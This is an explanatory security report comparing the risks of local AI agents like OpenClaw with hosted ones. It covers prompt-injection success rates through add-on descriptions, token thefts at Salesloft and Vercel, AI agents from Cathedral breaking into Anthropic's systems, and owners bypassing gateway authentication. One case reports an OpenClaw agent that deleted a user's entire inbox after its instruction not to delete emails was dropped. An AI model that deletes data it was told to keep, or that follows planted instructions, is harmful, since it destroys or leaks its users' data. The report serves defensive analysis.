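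OpenClaw's developers warn that small offline models are easier to steer with malicious instructions, and some evidence supports this. In the OpenClaw experiment, when the malicious instruction was in an add-on's written description, Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 75% of cases, while Opus 4.6, Anthropic's more capable model, did so in 3.3%. But both are cloud models, and PromptArmor gives no success rate for its attack on Ollama. Applying these results to a model that fits on a laptop is an extrapolation, though probably a sound one.

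Besides making a model more capable, a company can train it specifically to resist malicious instructions. Some attacks hardly depend on the model, though. When the malicious part of an add-on was a script rather than a written instruction, the attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded every time.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have run the same attack on the same agent both locally and in a hosted service and compared the results. Tenet came closest with fake bug reports that, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, worked on Windows and macOS computers and in automated cloud systems, but the published 85% figure does not separate them. Claude's chat service and Cowork shared a flaw, but that case doesn't allow a direct comparison either, because the two products gave the agent different files and tasks.

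A fair test would need an agent program that can run both on a laptop and on a provider's servers, with the same model, mailbox and malicious documents in each place. Researchers would have to run the test twice, once with default settings to measure the risk most people take, and once with identical permissions to see whether location itself matters.

They would also need to record more than whether the attack worked:

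- how often the agent followed the planted instruction, and how often data then got out
- which files, passwords and accounts the agent could reach at that moment
- whether the effect lasted into the next session, or after a restart
- whether the owner or the provider noticed, and how long it took
- how much ordinary work the agent still completed, since an agent that refuses everything is safe but useless

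The test would need nearly 400 independent attempts in each setting to tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence.

An agent would probably follow a malicious instruction about as often in either place, because the model would receive the same text. With default settings, a laptop would probably expose more files and passwords than a temporary hosted machine, and a changed setting could last longer on the laptop. Giving both agents the same permissions should remove much of that difference. Detection is the hardest to predict, because it depends on whether anyone is monitoring the laptop and how closely the provider monitors its servers.

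## What one break-in exposes, on a personal machine and at a provider

If an attacker manipulates an agent or breaks into the system it runs on, the damage depends on what the attacker can then reach. On a personal machine without a sandbox, that is usually everything the user's account can open: documents, saved logins, keys, messaging accounts and perhaps paired devices. Malware running under the same account can reach much the same things without having to trick the agent.

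A provider holds less data about each person than a personal machine does, but it serves far more people. An intruder there normally can't open files on a customer's laptop unless the customer controls a local agent from a web account. But the intruder may be able to steal access tokens for many customers' connected accounts at once, which has happened at least twice since 2025.

### Salesloft Drift

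Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use for sales and marketing. Its provider, Salesloft, hosts it. Customers connect Drift to services where they keep their data, such as the customer database Salesforce, and Salesloft stores an access token for each connection.

Intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. The main theft came between August 8 and 18, when the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce databases, as Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. The exports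 included customer support cases, where people sometimes paste passwords and keys.

Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Both statements could be right, because Salesforce has many customers and Google was counting organisations that might have lost data.

The attackers didn't have to fool the chat agent, and no setting on a customer's own computers would have stopped the theft. Only what each customer had connected limited what they could take. On August 9, they also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues stress that the attackers could reach only the accounts set up to work with Drift, not others at the same company.

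On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, which ended access through them for every customer at once. By then the attackers had held the tokens for at least seven weeks and had been exporting data for up to 12 days. Salesloft told customers who didn't use Salesforce that the theft had not affected them, but on August 28 Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token they had stored in Drift as compromised.

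### Context.ai and Vercel

The next breach passed through two companies. Context.ai makes AI tools for office work, and Vercel hosts websites for other businesses. Some early accounts of the breach have the wrong dates. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) originally said that it began in June 2024 and exposed secrets across Vercel's whole platform. A correction on April 21, 2026 gave this sequence:

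1. In about February 2026, a Context.ai employee's computer picked up Lumma Stealer, malware that copies saved passwords and tokens. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheats for the game Roblox.
2. In March, the attacker used the stolen credentials to enter Context.ai's cloud systems and copied access tokens belonging to users of its AI Office Suite.
3. One of those users worked at Vercel and had connected a work Google account. The token opened that account without a password.
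4. From the Google account, the attacker got into Vercel's internal systems. Vercel has not disclosed exactly how.
5. There the attacker read settings from a limited number of customers' projects. Such settings, called environment variables, often include keys for databases and payment services.

Vercel disclosed the breach on April 19. In its notice, quoted in *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal environments accessed* (Paganini, 2026), Vercel said that nobody can read back the variables that customers have marked as "sensitive", and that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed them. However, customers had to mark each variable themselves. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 keys and settings stored with Vercel.

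The full extent of the breach was still unclear after Vercel disclosed it. *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* (Apostol, 2026) reported on April 24 that Vercel had found more affected accounts, along with a separate and apparently unrelated incident. One customer said OpenAI had warned on April 10, nine days before Vercel told the public, about a leaked key that existed only at Vercel. Trend Micro notes that this is a single report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew. A forum seller also claimed to have Vercel's source code and about 580 employee records, but Trend Micro treats that claim as unverified.

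Vercel's customers had to replace keys because one Vercel employee had connected an account to Context.ai, a company those customers may never have heard of. Context.ai noticed the intruder in its cloud systems in March and shut them out, but nobody discovered that the tokens had been stolen until Vercel investigated. Shutting out an intruder or changing a password doesn't cancel a copied token.

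This is probably the best real-world example in favour of local agents. If the Vercel employee's token had existed only on their own disk, infecting somebody at Context.ai would not have been enough to get it. But the breach began with malware on one person's computer, and a local agent keeps its tokens on its user's computer.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral had permission to look for flaws under a programme for outside researchers, but the systems and data were real. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws.

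Cathedral's draft report lists salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirms that the researchers accessed a "limited set" of systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that these systems held business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. Anthropic says the researchers did not reach its source code, its model weights (the trained values that make up a model) or users' conversations with Claude.

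The two companies also disagree about how Cathedral behaved and how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic says that its monitoring noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that "we shut off their access the same day". It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, as good research practice requires. Both have a commercial interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic sells Claude. One of Cathedral's founders was also reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

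For someone using a hosted Claude agent, the confirmed exposure is fairly mild. A list of customers' contact details helps people who send fraudulent emails, but it doesn't give them access to anyone's mailbox. Anthropic says the researchers had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software directly. If its account is right, the separation between its office systems and its product worked. However, neither Chowdhary nor Yildirim mentions the tokens that connect Claude to customers' other accounts, the kind the thieves wanted at Salesloft and Context.ai.

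### Malware that collects agents' keys and memories

Lumma Stealer is an infostealer, a type of malware that copies valuable data from a computer and sends it to a criminal. Infostealers are common. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) says criminals can rent one for as little as a few hundred dollars a month. In the data it reports from the security company Wiz, keys for Amazon's cloud made up 46% of the stolen secrets and keys for AI platforms about 5%.

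The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that the security company Hudson Rock had found a case in which an infostealer copied an OpenClaw owner's files from an infected computer. The malware had no component written for OpenClaw and collected the files in a general sweep. It took the gateway's token, the private key that identifies the owner's device, and the files containing the agent's instructions and memories. Hudson Rock thinks the memories probably included private messages, upcoming appointments and daily notes on the owner's activities.

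A thief elsewhere can use the stolen token to control the agent only if they can reach the gateway, which by default listens only on localhost. Any keys for outside services would work from anywhere until the owner cancelled them, and the owner could not undo the exposure of a diary. Hudson Rock's warning of a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity comes from its own AI system's assessment of what an attacker could do. The company doesn't report that anyone used the files.

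Hudson Rock predicted that criminals would start to target agents deliberately, and they have. Gen Digital, which makes antivirus software, describes two infostealers, Amatera and Remus, that look for data from coding agents, including Claude, Cursor and Cline. Over three months, it detected them among tens of thousands of its Windows users, though it notes that these were not successful infections and that the figures may overlap. In October, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reported a similar warning from Symantec about new versions of another infostealer.

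People who use hosted agents are exposed to the same malware. Anthropic warned in late summer 2026 that infostealers were taking the session cookies that keep Claude users signed in (Arntz, 2026, *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense*). The thieves were using up the victims' paid allowances (Arntz, 2026; Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Warning*). A thief with account access could presumably also read old conversations, and perhaps use connected services.

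An infostealer would copy the browser's logins from a personal computer even if no agent ran on it. A local agent adds its own tokens and keys, its conversation history and stored details of its owner's life, all in one folder. It might add little for someone who has told the agent very little.

### The sale of access to a chief executive's computer

On February 22, 2026, someone on the criminal forum BreachForums offered to sell full control of a computer belonging to the chief executive of a small British automation company. Simonovich found the listing while working for the network security company Cato Networks and described it in *When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor* (2026). The price of $25,000 in cryptocurrency included the company's production database and the executive's OpenClaw assistant, with all its conversations, a token for his Telegram bot and keys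 to a trading account. The seller said the executive was chatting with the assistant at that moment.

Simonovich argues that the assistant was the most valuable target because it already held information the buyer would otherwise have had to gather. An intruder normally spends weeks working out who matters in a company and where the money is. The executive had told the agent about his family, hobbies and finances, and OpenClaw had saved it all as readable text. A fraudster could use these details, for example, to write a convincing message to the company's accountant.

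The listing is only an advertisement, so it is weak evidence for VentureBeat's claim that companies trust AI agents too much. The seller had joined the forum that month and had no reputation there, and Simonovich doesn't report checking that the access was real. He calls OpenClaw the backdoor but doesn't explain how the intruder got in. The seller's headline listed control of the computer, the database and administrator access before the assistant's chats, so it is hard to tell how much of the price was for the agent. Cato also sells a product that blocks unauthorised assistants like OpenClaw.

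### Attacks that took place and demonstrations

| | Personal machines | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Reported thefts by criminals | An OpenClaw owner's keys and memories; session cookies for Claude accounts | Salesloft Drift; Context.ai and Vercel |
| Attempts and unproven claims | Infostealers found among tens of thousands of antivirus users; the instruction file in a Downloads folder; the executive's computer | The forum sale of Vercel's data |
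| Researchers inside a company's live systems | None described here | Cathedral at Anthropic |
| Demonstrations | ClawJacked, AutoJack, the built-in browsers, Claude Dispatch | EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent |

Thefts from providers have been larger and better documented. Personal machines are almost certainly attacked more often, judging by how common infostealers are, but in most of those attacks nobody knows whether an agent's data was stolen. Thefts from providers are also more likely to be reported. A company that loses customers' data usually has to tell them, and in Europe it has 72 hours to notify the regulator, while someone whose files are stolen from a laptop may never find out.

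Researchers have demonstrated data leaks more often in hosted products than in local agents, at least in PromptArmor's list. Their demonstrations of attacks that run programs on the victim's own computer mostly involve local agents.

At Salesloft, at Context.ai and on the OpenClaw owner's computer, criminals copied credentials and files without needing to steer an agent. Most of the researchers' demonstrations instead rely on prompt injection or on a web page that connects to localhost. Those attacks may become common later, but so far the greatest proven danger, both on personal machines and at providers, is the theft of the stored tokens that agents need.

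### Many small losses against one large one

Depth and breadth can pull in opposite directions, and some arithmetic helps. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a million people run local agents and another million use a single hosted provider. Each local user has a 1% chance a year of a break-in that costs them $2,000, and these break-ins are independent of one another. The provider has a 2% chance a year of a breach that costs every customer $500. The loss per person is smaller because customers connected only some of their accounts.

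| | Local agents | One provider |
|---|---|---|
| A user's chance of being a victim in a year | 1% | 2% |
| Loss per victim | $2,000 | $500 |
| Expected loss per user per year | $20 | $10 |
| Victims in a typical year | About 10,000 | None |
| Victims in a year with a breach at the provider | About 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected loss for all users per year | $20 million | $10 million |
| The same, with $1 billion of extra costs to others when everyone is hit at once | $20 million | $30 million |

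The expected loss is the chance of a break-in multiplied by its cost, so it is $20 a year for someone who runs the agent locally and $10 for someone who uses a provider. On these numbers, a sensible person would choose the provider, even though they are twice as likely to be a victim of a break-in there.

The order is the same across a million users, but the two groups' losses follow very different patterns over time. The local group would have between 9,800 and 10,200 victims in about 95% of years, and would lose close to $20 million every year. The provider's customers would lose nothing in most years and $500 million in about one year in 50.

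That pattern may matter to society because a bank can help a few hundred customers a week but not a million at once, and because thieves can use data from one large breach to break into other companies, as they tried to do after Salesloft. Suppose a breach at the provider causes another $1 billion of this kind of damage. The expected cost to society is then 2% of $1.5 billion, or $30 million a year, which is more than the cost with local agents. Local agents are cheaper for society whenever the extra damage exceeds $500 million. Each user would still prefer the provider, because other people would bear most of that damage.

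Individual users can differ from the average too. An owner who keeps the machine clean and the agent up to date might cut their risk to 0.2% a year, for an expected loss of $4, and would be better off running the agent locally. A hosted customer can't make the provider more careful, but they can connect fewer accounts to limit their losses.

The weakest assumption is that local break-ins are independent. If one flaw in a shared program let an attacker into a fifth of those million machines at once, the loss would be $400 million, nearly as much as the direct loss from the breach at the provider. How likely that is depends largely on how many owners leave their agents reachable from outside and how long they take to install a fix.

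## How owners and providers configure, vet and repair agents

The owner of a local agent decides who can connect to it, which version to run and which add-ons to install. If the agent is open source, the owner can also read its code. Supporters of local agents count this control as a safety advantage, but it helps only if owners use it well or the default settings are safe. The provider of a hosted agent makes most of these decisions for its customers, who often don't see them.

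One test of how well owners configure their agents is how many leave a private agent open to strangers. Companies that scan the internet can count such agents without breaking into them. They contact public addresses and check the replies for signs of a particular program, such as its web page title or browser tab icon.

### Counting OpenClaw gateways on the open internet

*OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the scanning company Censys, reported 21,639 exposed instances of OpenClaw on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. *Beyond the Hype*, by the security-rating company SecurityScorecard, put the number at 40,214 in February. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported that the count had passed 135,000 by February 12. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did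 Not* (2026), which searched Censys's data, reported 63,070 at the end of March.

These counts measure different things, as does one by João Cruz of the security company Bitsight (Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*).

| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 to February 8 | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Different instances seen at least once in daily scans of OpenClaw's usual port |
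| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | Control panels titled "Clawdbot" or "Moltbot" |
| February 9 | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Instances recognised by their icon |
| February 9 | SecurityScorecard | 28,663 | Internet addresses with at least one control panel |
| February 12 | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | Instances in its continuing scan |
| March 31 | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Live services that Censys identifies as OpenClaw on four ports |

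Censys searched for the control panel's two old titles just after the project was renamed OpenClaw, so it missed owners who had already updated. SecurityScorecard found 24,034 instances when it searched by title, then 40,214 when it searched by icon. It describes the difference as growth within 24 hours, but the change of method could explain much of it. It found about 1.4 instances per address, so its two February 9 figures are compatible.

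The evidence doesn't establish whether exposure is rising or falling. CyberDesserts calculates that it fell by 53% between February and the end of March, and credits owners with cleaning up, but this compares one company's count of 135,000 with another company's 63,070. Censys's own data would show exposure almost tripling since January, but only by comparing two different kinds of search. SecurityScorecard later updated its report to list about 42,900 addresses, which suggests that the 135,000 instances were on far fewer machines. CyberDesserts counted most machines only once, so 42,900 is probably the fairer comparison, and it points to a rise.

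A count of OpenClaw alone from the second half of 2026 is hard to find. An undated dashboard described by fanweixiao in *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* lists 605,904 instances, but it also promotes a company that sells secure hosting for agents. The nearest reliable figure covers 43 AI tools together. Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, reported on July 23 that Censys (2026) had found these tools exposed at more than 294,000 addresses, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Exposed AI software is therefore becoming more common overall, though exposed OpenClaw instances may not be.

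A stranger can't necessarily control an exposed agent, since most of the instances Censys found still required a token. But Cruz found that OpenClaw would accept the letter "a" as a password or token, and before the release that introduced the name OpenClaw, owners could switch authentication off. The number of truly open agents is lower than the headline counts, but none of these scans shows by how much.

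Most owners had probably not exposed their agents. Fort wrote in mid-February, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, that millions of people were running OpenClaw. That estimate is loose, but if there were even two million installations, the 135,000 exposed ones would be less than 7% of them.

Owners who did expose an agent could not assume it would go unnoticed. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and received the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, while the more skilled ones ignored the model and attacked the gateway. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, July 2026) describes similar searches in two weeks of logs from an ordinary small web server.

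### "Self-hosted" often means a rented server

According to Censys, OpenClaw listens only on the local machine by default. OpenClaw's documentation describes the same default, except for container images. SecurityScorecard blames the exposure on OpenClaw's default settings, saying that a new installation accepts connections from every network, and Constantinescu repeats this. The claim seems too broad, though it fits people who installed the container version without checking its settings.

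Cruz explains many of the cases more convincingly. People want to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rent a server for about $5 and open the control panel to the internet. OpenClaw shows a warning during setup and an error message when they first connect from outside. To get around the error, some frustrated owners switch off a check on which device is connecting. Others put a relay program in front of the gateway, which can make every visitor look local and leave the agent with no authentication.

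The scans support this account. Censys found at least 30% of instances on Alibaba's cloud, although it warns that its view may be skewed. CyberDesserts found about half on servers belonging to the Chinese cloud companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. SecurityScorecard also reports a heavy concentration at hosting companies, but its shares for individual companies are of little use because they add up to more than 150%.

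CyberDesserts suggests that warnings published in English did not reach many Chinese owners. This is plausible, because China had an OpenClaw boom, with mass installation events outside Tencent's headquarters and local subsidies for companies building on the software. In March, the authorities told government agencies and state-run companies not to install it on office devices, but the order did not cover private owners who rent cloud servers.

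A home computer is usually behind a router that rejects incoming connections, while a rented server often has a public address from the start. The exposure counts are therefore much better evidence about agents on rented servers than about agents on home laptops. A rented server may also hold less to steal than a laptop, although CyberDesserts found databases on thousands of the machines and could not tell whether they held real data.

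### MCP and Ollama servers

MCP servers can be exposed in the same way. The MCP standard doesn't require them to check who is connecting. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services at 8,758 addresses on April 28, 2026. By May 6 the total was over 21,000, but Censys had started looking only on April 24, so part of the increase came from finding services that were already online.

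Some of these services offer weather or news and may well be public on purpose. Censys classified 687 others as giving control over the machine they run on, and about 90 had a tool whose name plainly meant "run a command". Censys read the lists of tools without trying any, so it doesn't know how many worked, and it suspects that one server full of apparent company passwords was a decoy. Another server seemed to be a personal Mac laptop and listed tools for running commands and reading the clipboard. It was reachable through Tailscale, a private network service that many people use to keep their machines off the public internet.

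Exposed Ollama servers are more numerous and less dangerous. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, recorded 175,108 of them over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. An analysis on longform.social estimated that 25,000 to 30,000 were exposed on May 11, 2026, which is a better guide to how many are online at once.

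Ollama listens only on localhost until its owner changes a setting, so these owners must have changed it, perhaps by following a guide. Many of the servers seem to be in people's homes. Between 32% and 56% of them, depending on how SentinelLABS classified the networks, were on telephone and internet companies' networks, which include home connections.

Anyone who finds an open Ollama server can use the owner's hardware and electricity, for example to write spam. A model that can produce tool calls still needs an agent program to carry them out, so SentinelLABS probably overstates the danger when it says that nearly half the servers have tool-calling abilities that let them run code. The scan didn't establish how many servers were connected to such a program.

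### Repairs that owners have to install

OpenClaw fixed ClawJacked within a day of hearing about it, but the fix protects only people who install it. The exposure scans give a rough idea of how long people take to do so.

On January 29, OpenClaw released fixes for three serious flaws, including the one that leaked the owner's token through a malicious link. At about the same time, the control panel's title changed to OpenClaw. When SecurityScorecard checked 23,505 panels around February 9, 11 days after the release, only 22% had the new title. The other 78% were still running versions from before the fixes.

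Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's overall figure as 63% vulnerable. This doesn't fit well with the 78%, and the two probably refer to different groups of instances. In the same data, 12,812 instances, or about 45% of the 28,663 addresses, had a flaw that could let an attacker take over the machine. SecurityScorecard's updated report gives 15,200 out of 42,900, or 35%. The share fell, but the number of vulnerable agents grew because many more people had installed OpenClaw.

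"Vulnerable" here means running a version with a known flaw. Attackers had not necessarily broken into these agents, and might have needed the owner's unwitting help to do so. The token flaw also worked against agents that listened only on localhost, so owners who had kept their agents private but had not updated them were at risk too. An internet scan cannot count those private agents.

SecurityScorecard linked 549 OpenClaw instances to "prior breach activity", meaning that the organisation hosting the instance appears in records of past data breaches. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) instead took the figure to mean that attackers had already compromised some of the systems. A big cloud company could easily appear in such records for reasons unrelated to OpenClaw.

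If 22% of OpenClaw's owners updated in the first 11 days, and 22% of the remainder did so in every 11 days after that, the average owner would take about 44 days to update. Roughly 16% would still be vulnerable after 81 days, the time OpenAI took to fix ZombieAgent for everybody. The real share could be higher, because the 22% includes people who had only just installed OpenClaw and got the repaired version automatically, or lower, because people who leave a control panel open to the internet are probably more careless than most owners.

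On these numbers, the average OpenClaw owner would be protected sooner than ChatGPT's users were, but the two delays carry different risks. Radware kept ZombieAgent private until OpenAI had fixed it, so few people knew how to exploit it during those 81 days. OpenClaw's fixes were public, and attack code was circulating before most exposed owners had installed them, so owners who update slowly are at greatest risk after a fix is released.

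Some people were installing old versions. Cruz saw the number of instances under the name Moltbot rise after the project dropped that name, and could not find out why. SecurityScorecard suspects that people are copying the same insecure setup templates. Outdated templates would also explain the rise Cruz saw, and an owner who used one would start with known flaws.

Careful owners can have good reasons to delay an upgrade. OpenClaw 2.0 moves all past conversations into a new database, and Help Net Security warns that anyone who goes back to an older version will not see the conversations they have had since upgrading. It recommends making and testing a backup first. A person who depends on the agent every day might sensibly let others try the new version first, but would meanwhile stay exposed to any flaw it fixes.

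### What a provider changes for everyone

A provider avoids this problem on its own servers, where one repair reaches all customers. But customers can't postpone a change they dislike, and they usually can't check which version of the agent program is handling their mail.

The provider also chooses the defaults. In August 2026, Anthropic extended Claude's memory, which stores facts about the user, to Cowork tasks in the cloud. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), memory is on by default for individual plans and off by default for companies on Team and Enterprise plans. Claude therefore builds up a store of personal details about individuals who never open the settings. Users can view and delete what Claude remembers, and Claude leaves out subjects such as health unless they choose otherwise.

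Makers of local agents can change defaults too. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced that "auto mode" had become Claude Code's default for handling permissions. Users who run the program on their own machines can often delay an update or change the setting afterwards, but only if they read the announcement.

An update may also loosen an agent's limits. OpenClaw's *Release notes* for the version after 2.0 say that one session of an agent can now work with the same agent's other sessions by default, unless it runs in a sandbox. An owner who promptly installed every repair would have received this change too. The OpenClaw page on trust describes a wider default, under which an agent outside a sandbox can read and search every session on the gateway, including other people's. This may be convenient for one person with several agents, but a malicious document read in one session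 could direct the agent to private conversations in another.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 leaves to the owner

OpenClaw 2.0 made it harder to expose an agent by accident. Its guided setup stops a network installation that would leave the agent open without authentication. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* says the gateway also refuses connections from other machines until authentication works. These changes address some of the worst mistakes behind the February counts, at least for people who have installed them.

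Other protections still depend on the owner:

- The sandbox and the approval prompts for commands are still off. When an owner does turn on the standard sandbox, it is strict, with no network access and most of its files read-only.
- Incognito mode is off. Even when it is on, whoever runs the gateway can watch the conversation live, and the agent's tools can still write files.
- To start faster, the dashboard keeps a copy of part of the transcript, unencrypted, in the browser's own storage. Someone else who uses the same computer account could find it there.

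The new version also lets several people share a session, with different rights to read, suggest or take part. OpenClaw's developers say these rights are meant to keep colleagues who trust each other from getting in each other's way, and are not a security boundary. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways. A family or small office could easily miss this, because a setting labelled "read only" looks like protection.

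OpenClaw's choices make sense for its intended user, a single person who wants the agent to get things done, but that person also has to know which protections are off. OpenClaw includes a command that checks an installation for risky settings. In a test summarised by ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), the check correctly reported that the sandbox was off while web access was on. The warning by itself did not stop the agent, which was running a small local model on a Mac Mini, from reading, changing and deleting files outside its working folder.

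Owners can also wrongly assume that an instruction is as binding as a setting. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenClaw user who had told the agent not to delete any emails. While working through a large mailbox, the program shortened the conversation to fit the model's limit and dropped that instruction. The agent then deleted the entire inbox. No attacker was involved. An access token that allowed reading but not deleting would have prevented the loss even without the instruction.

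### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace

Owners can add abilities to an OpenClaw agent by installing skills, which are packages of written instructions and often code. Many come from ClawHub, the project's public marketplace. A skill can do whatever the agent can do, so installing one means trusting its author with the files and accounts the agent can access.

Criminals noticed this almost as soon as OpenClaw became popular. On February 3, Fortune (2026) described a report of 14 fake skills that had appeared on ClawHub within days. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the owner's computer. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online attacks, also pointed readers to a report by the security company Koi of 341 malicious skills.

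CyberDesserts cites a much larger figure from another security company, Snyk, which found a risk of prompt injection in 36% of all available skills. A badly written skill can carry that risk even if its author intended no attack. None of these counts shows how many people installed a malicious skill, so an owner can't use them to estimate how likely infection is.

Ying and colleagues blame the marketplace for publishing skills without a rigorous check of the code or a signature to prove who wrote it. OpenClaw has since added a scan at installation. According to the notes for a test release in late March (OpenClaw), the program now refuses by default to install a skill if it finds seriously dangerous code or cannot complete the scan, but owners can override the refusal.

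Despite this, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a new group of malicious skills in June, including two infostealers for Macs. A scan for dangerous code is also poorly suited to catching skills that do harm through written instructions, because those instructions contain no code.

Add-ons written in good faith can also be dangerous. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to search more than 19,000 published MCP server projects for flaws, then checked samples by hand. It estimates that 600 to 1,650 contain a flaw an attacker could use. About 43% of the projects its reviewers classed as vulnerable showed signs of AI-written code. An owner who picks a tool from a public list is unlikely to look for such flaws, and reading the code would help only a small minority of owners.

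A provider can inspect add-ons before offering them and withdraw a bad one from every account at once. That advantage shrinks when customers connect outside tools the provider has not examined.

### The Trail of Bits audit

Few owners can review OpenClaw's code themselves, but they benefit if an expert does. In September 2026, OpenClaw published the results of an audit by Trail of Bits. OpenAI, a donor to OpenClaw's foundation, arranged the work through a programme called Patch the Planet. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped search the code, and people at Trail of Bits reviewed the findings.

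According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the audit confirmed 24 flaws: two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. None was critical. The same kinds of mistake kept coming up:

- Permissions got lost along the way. When one request set off several steps, the limits on the first step did not always apply to the later ones. A person with restricted rights might get something done by having one agent ask another.
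- One thing had several internal names. A rule that blocks an account under one name may not recognise it under another.
- The program checked one thing and did another. It might approve an action on a particular file, for example, and then carry out the action on a different one.

The auditors also concluded that a program has to recheck people's access during tasks that run for hours. Otherwise, a task will continue with somebody's access after the owner has withdrawn it.

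Access-control software has long had these problems, and agents that pass work to each other make them harder. They don't involve fooling the model. An audit like this can make the limits around an agent more reliable, but it doesn't measure how easily a malicious email can steer the agent within those limits.

OpenClaw says it has fixed everything that needed action. The fixes are in version 2026.8.1, which is OpenClaw 2.0, and in 2026.7.33, a long-term support release for owners who want them without a major upgrade and its new database. Anyone on an older version can now read a published account of the kinds of mistake their software contains.

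### Public code and closed servers

Defenders of local agents can fairly reply that people found these flaws because the code is open. Before Trail of Bits did its work, the security company AISLE had used its own AI system to find and help fix 15 flaws in OpenClaw within a couple of weeks. Fort, who wrote AISLE's account, complained that very few of the people running OpenClaw were checking it. AISLE has something to sell, but the fixes help everyone who installs them.

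Such checks are also getting easier. In October, *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude had found 493 issues across 25 open-source projects. They included protections that had stopped working unnoticed, and weaknesses that led to fixes in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to servers. Attackers can search public code in the same way, so open code benefits owners who update quickly but puts those who don't at greater risk.

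For a hosted agent, comparable evidence would be a public report by a named auditor who had access to the agent program on the provider's servers. It would give each flaw's severity, its cause and when the provider fixed it. Many companies that host software pay for audits of their security procedures against general standards such as SOC 2, but they usually share the full reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential. A good result is reassuring, but the public can't learn from it whether an agent's permissions carry over correctly from one step to the next.

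Most of the detailed public evidence about hosted agents in the cases above comes from outside researchers, such as those who found EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, and from providers' descriptions of their designs. Researchers with an ordinary account can test what an agent does, but they can't read the code that controls whose data it may use. They are therefore more likely to catch data leaking through an image than a running task that keeps its access after the user has revoked it.

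That second kind of flaw could do more harm at a provider than in OpenClaw, because a provider's servers keep millions of strangers' accounts apart, while an OpenClaw gateway serves one owner or team. Providers have strong reasons to examine that separation closely and can pay for better reviewers than a free project can. Customers generally have to ask for the reviewers' findings.

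## Safeguards for personal agents and for networked ones

No single safeguard stops all four attackers. A random token keeps out a web page but doesn't stop a malicious email, and a sandbox on a laptop can't protect the access tokens a provider stores. The table lists the safeguard that probably matters most in each situation, with its main drawback.

| Attacker | Personal deployment | Networked deployment | Hosted agent |
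|---|---|---|---|
| A web page | A random token and an origin check on the gateway. Cost: the owner has to approve new apps and browsers. | A login on every route to the gateway. Cost: everyone signs in more often. | A separate credential for each device that can steer the user's computer. Cost: extra sign-ins. |
| The author of a document | A sandbox with only the files for the task. Cost: setup time, and the agent can't open anything else. | An agent with few tools and no personal accounts for messages from other people. Cost: several agents to maintain. | Few connected accounts, read-only where possible. Cost: the user sends replies and makes changes by hand. |
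| A stranger on the network | A gateway that listens only on localhost. Cost: no direct access from other devices. | A private tunnel instead of an open port. Cost: software and a key on each device. | A passkey or a second login step. Cost: trouble for a user who loses the device. |
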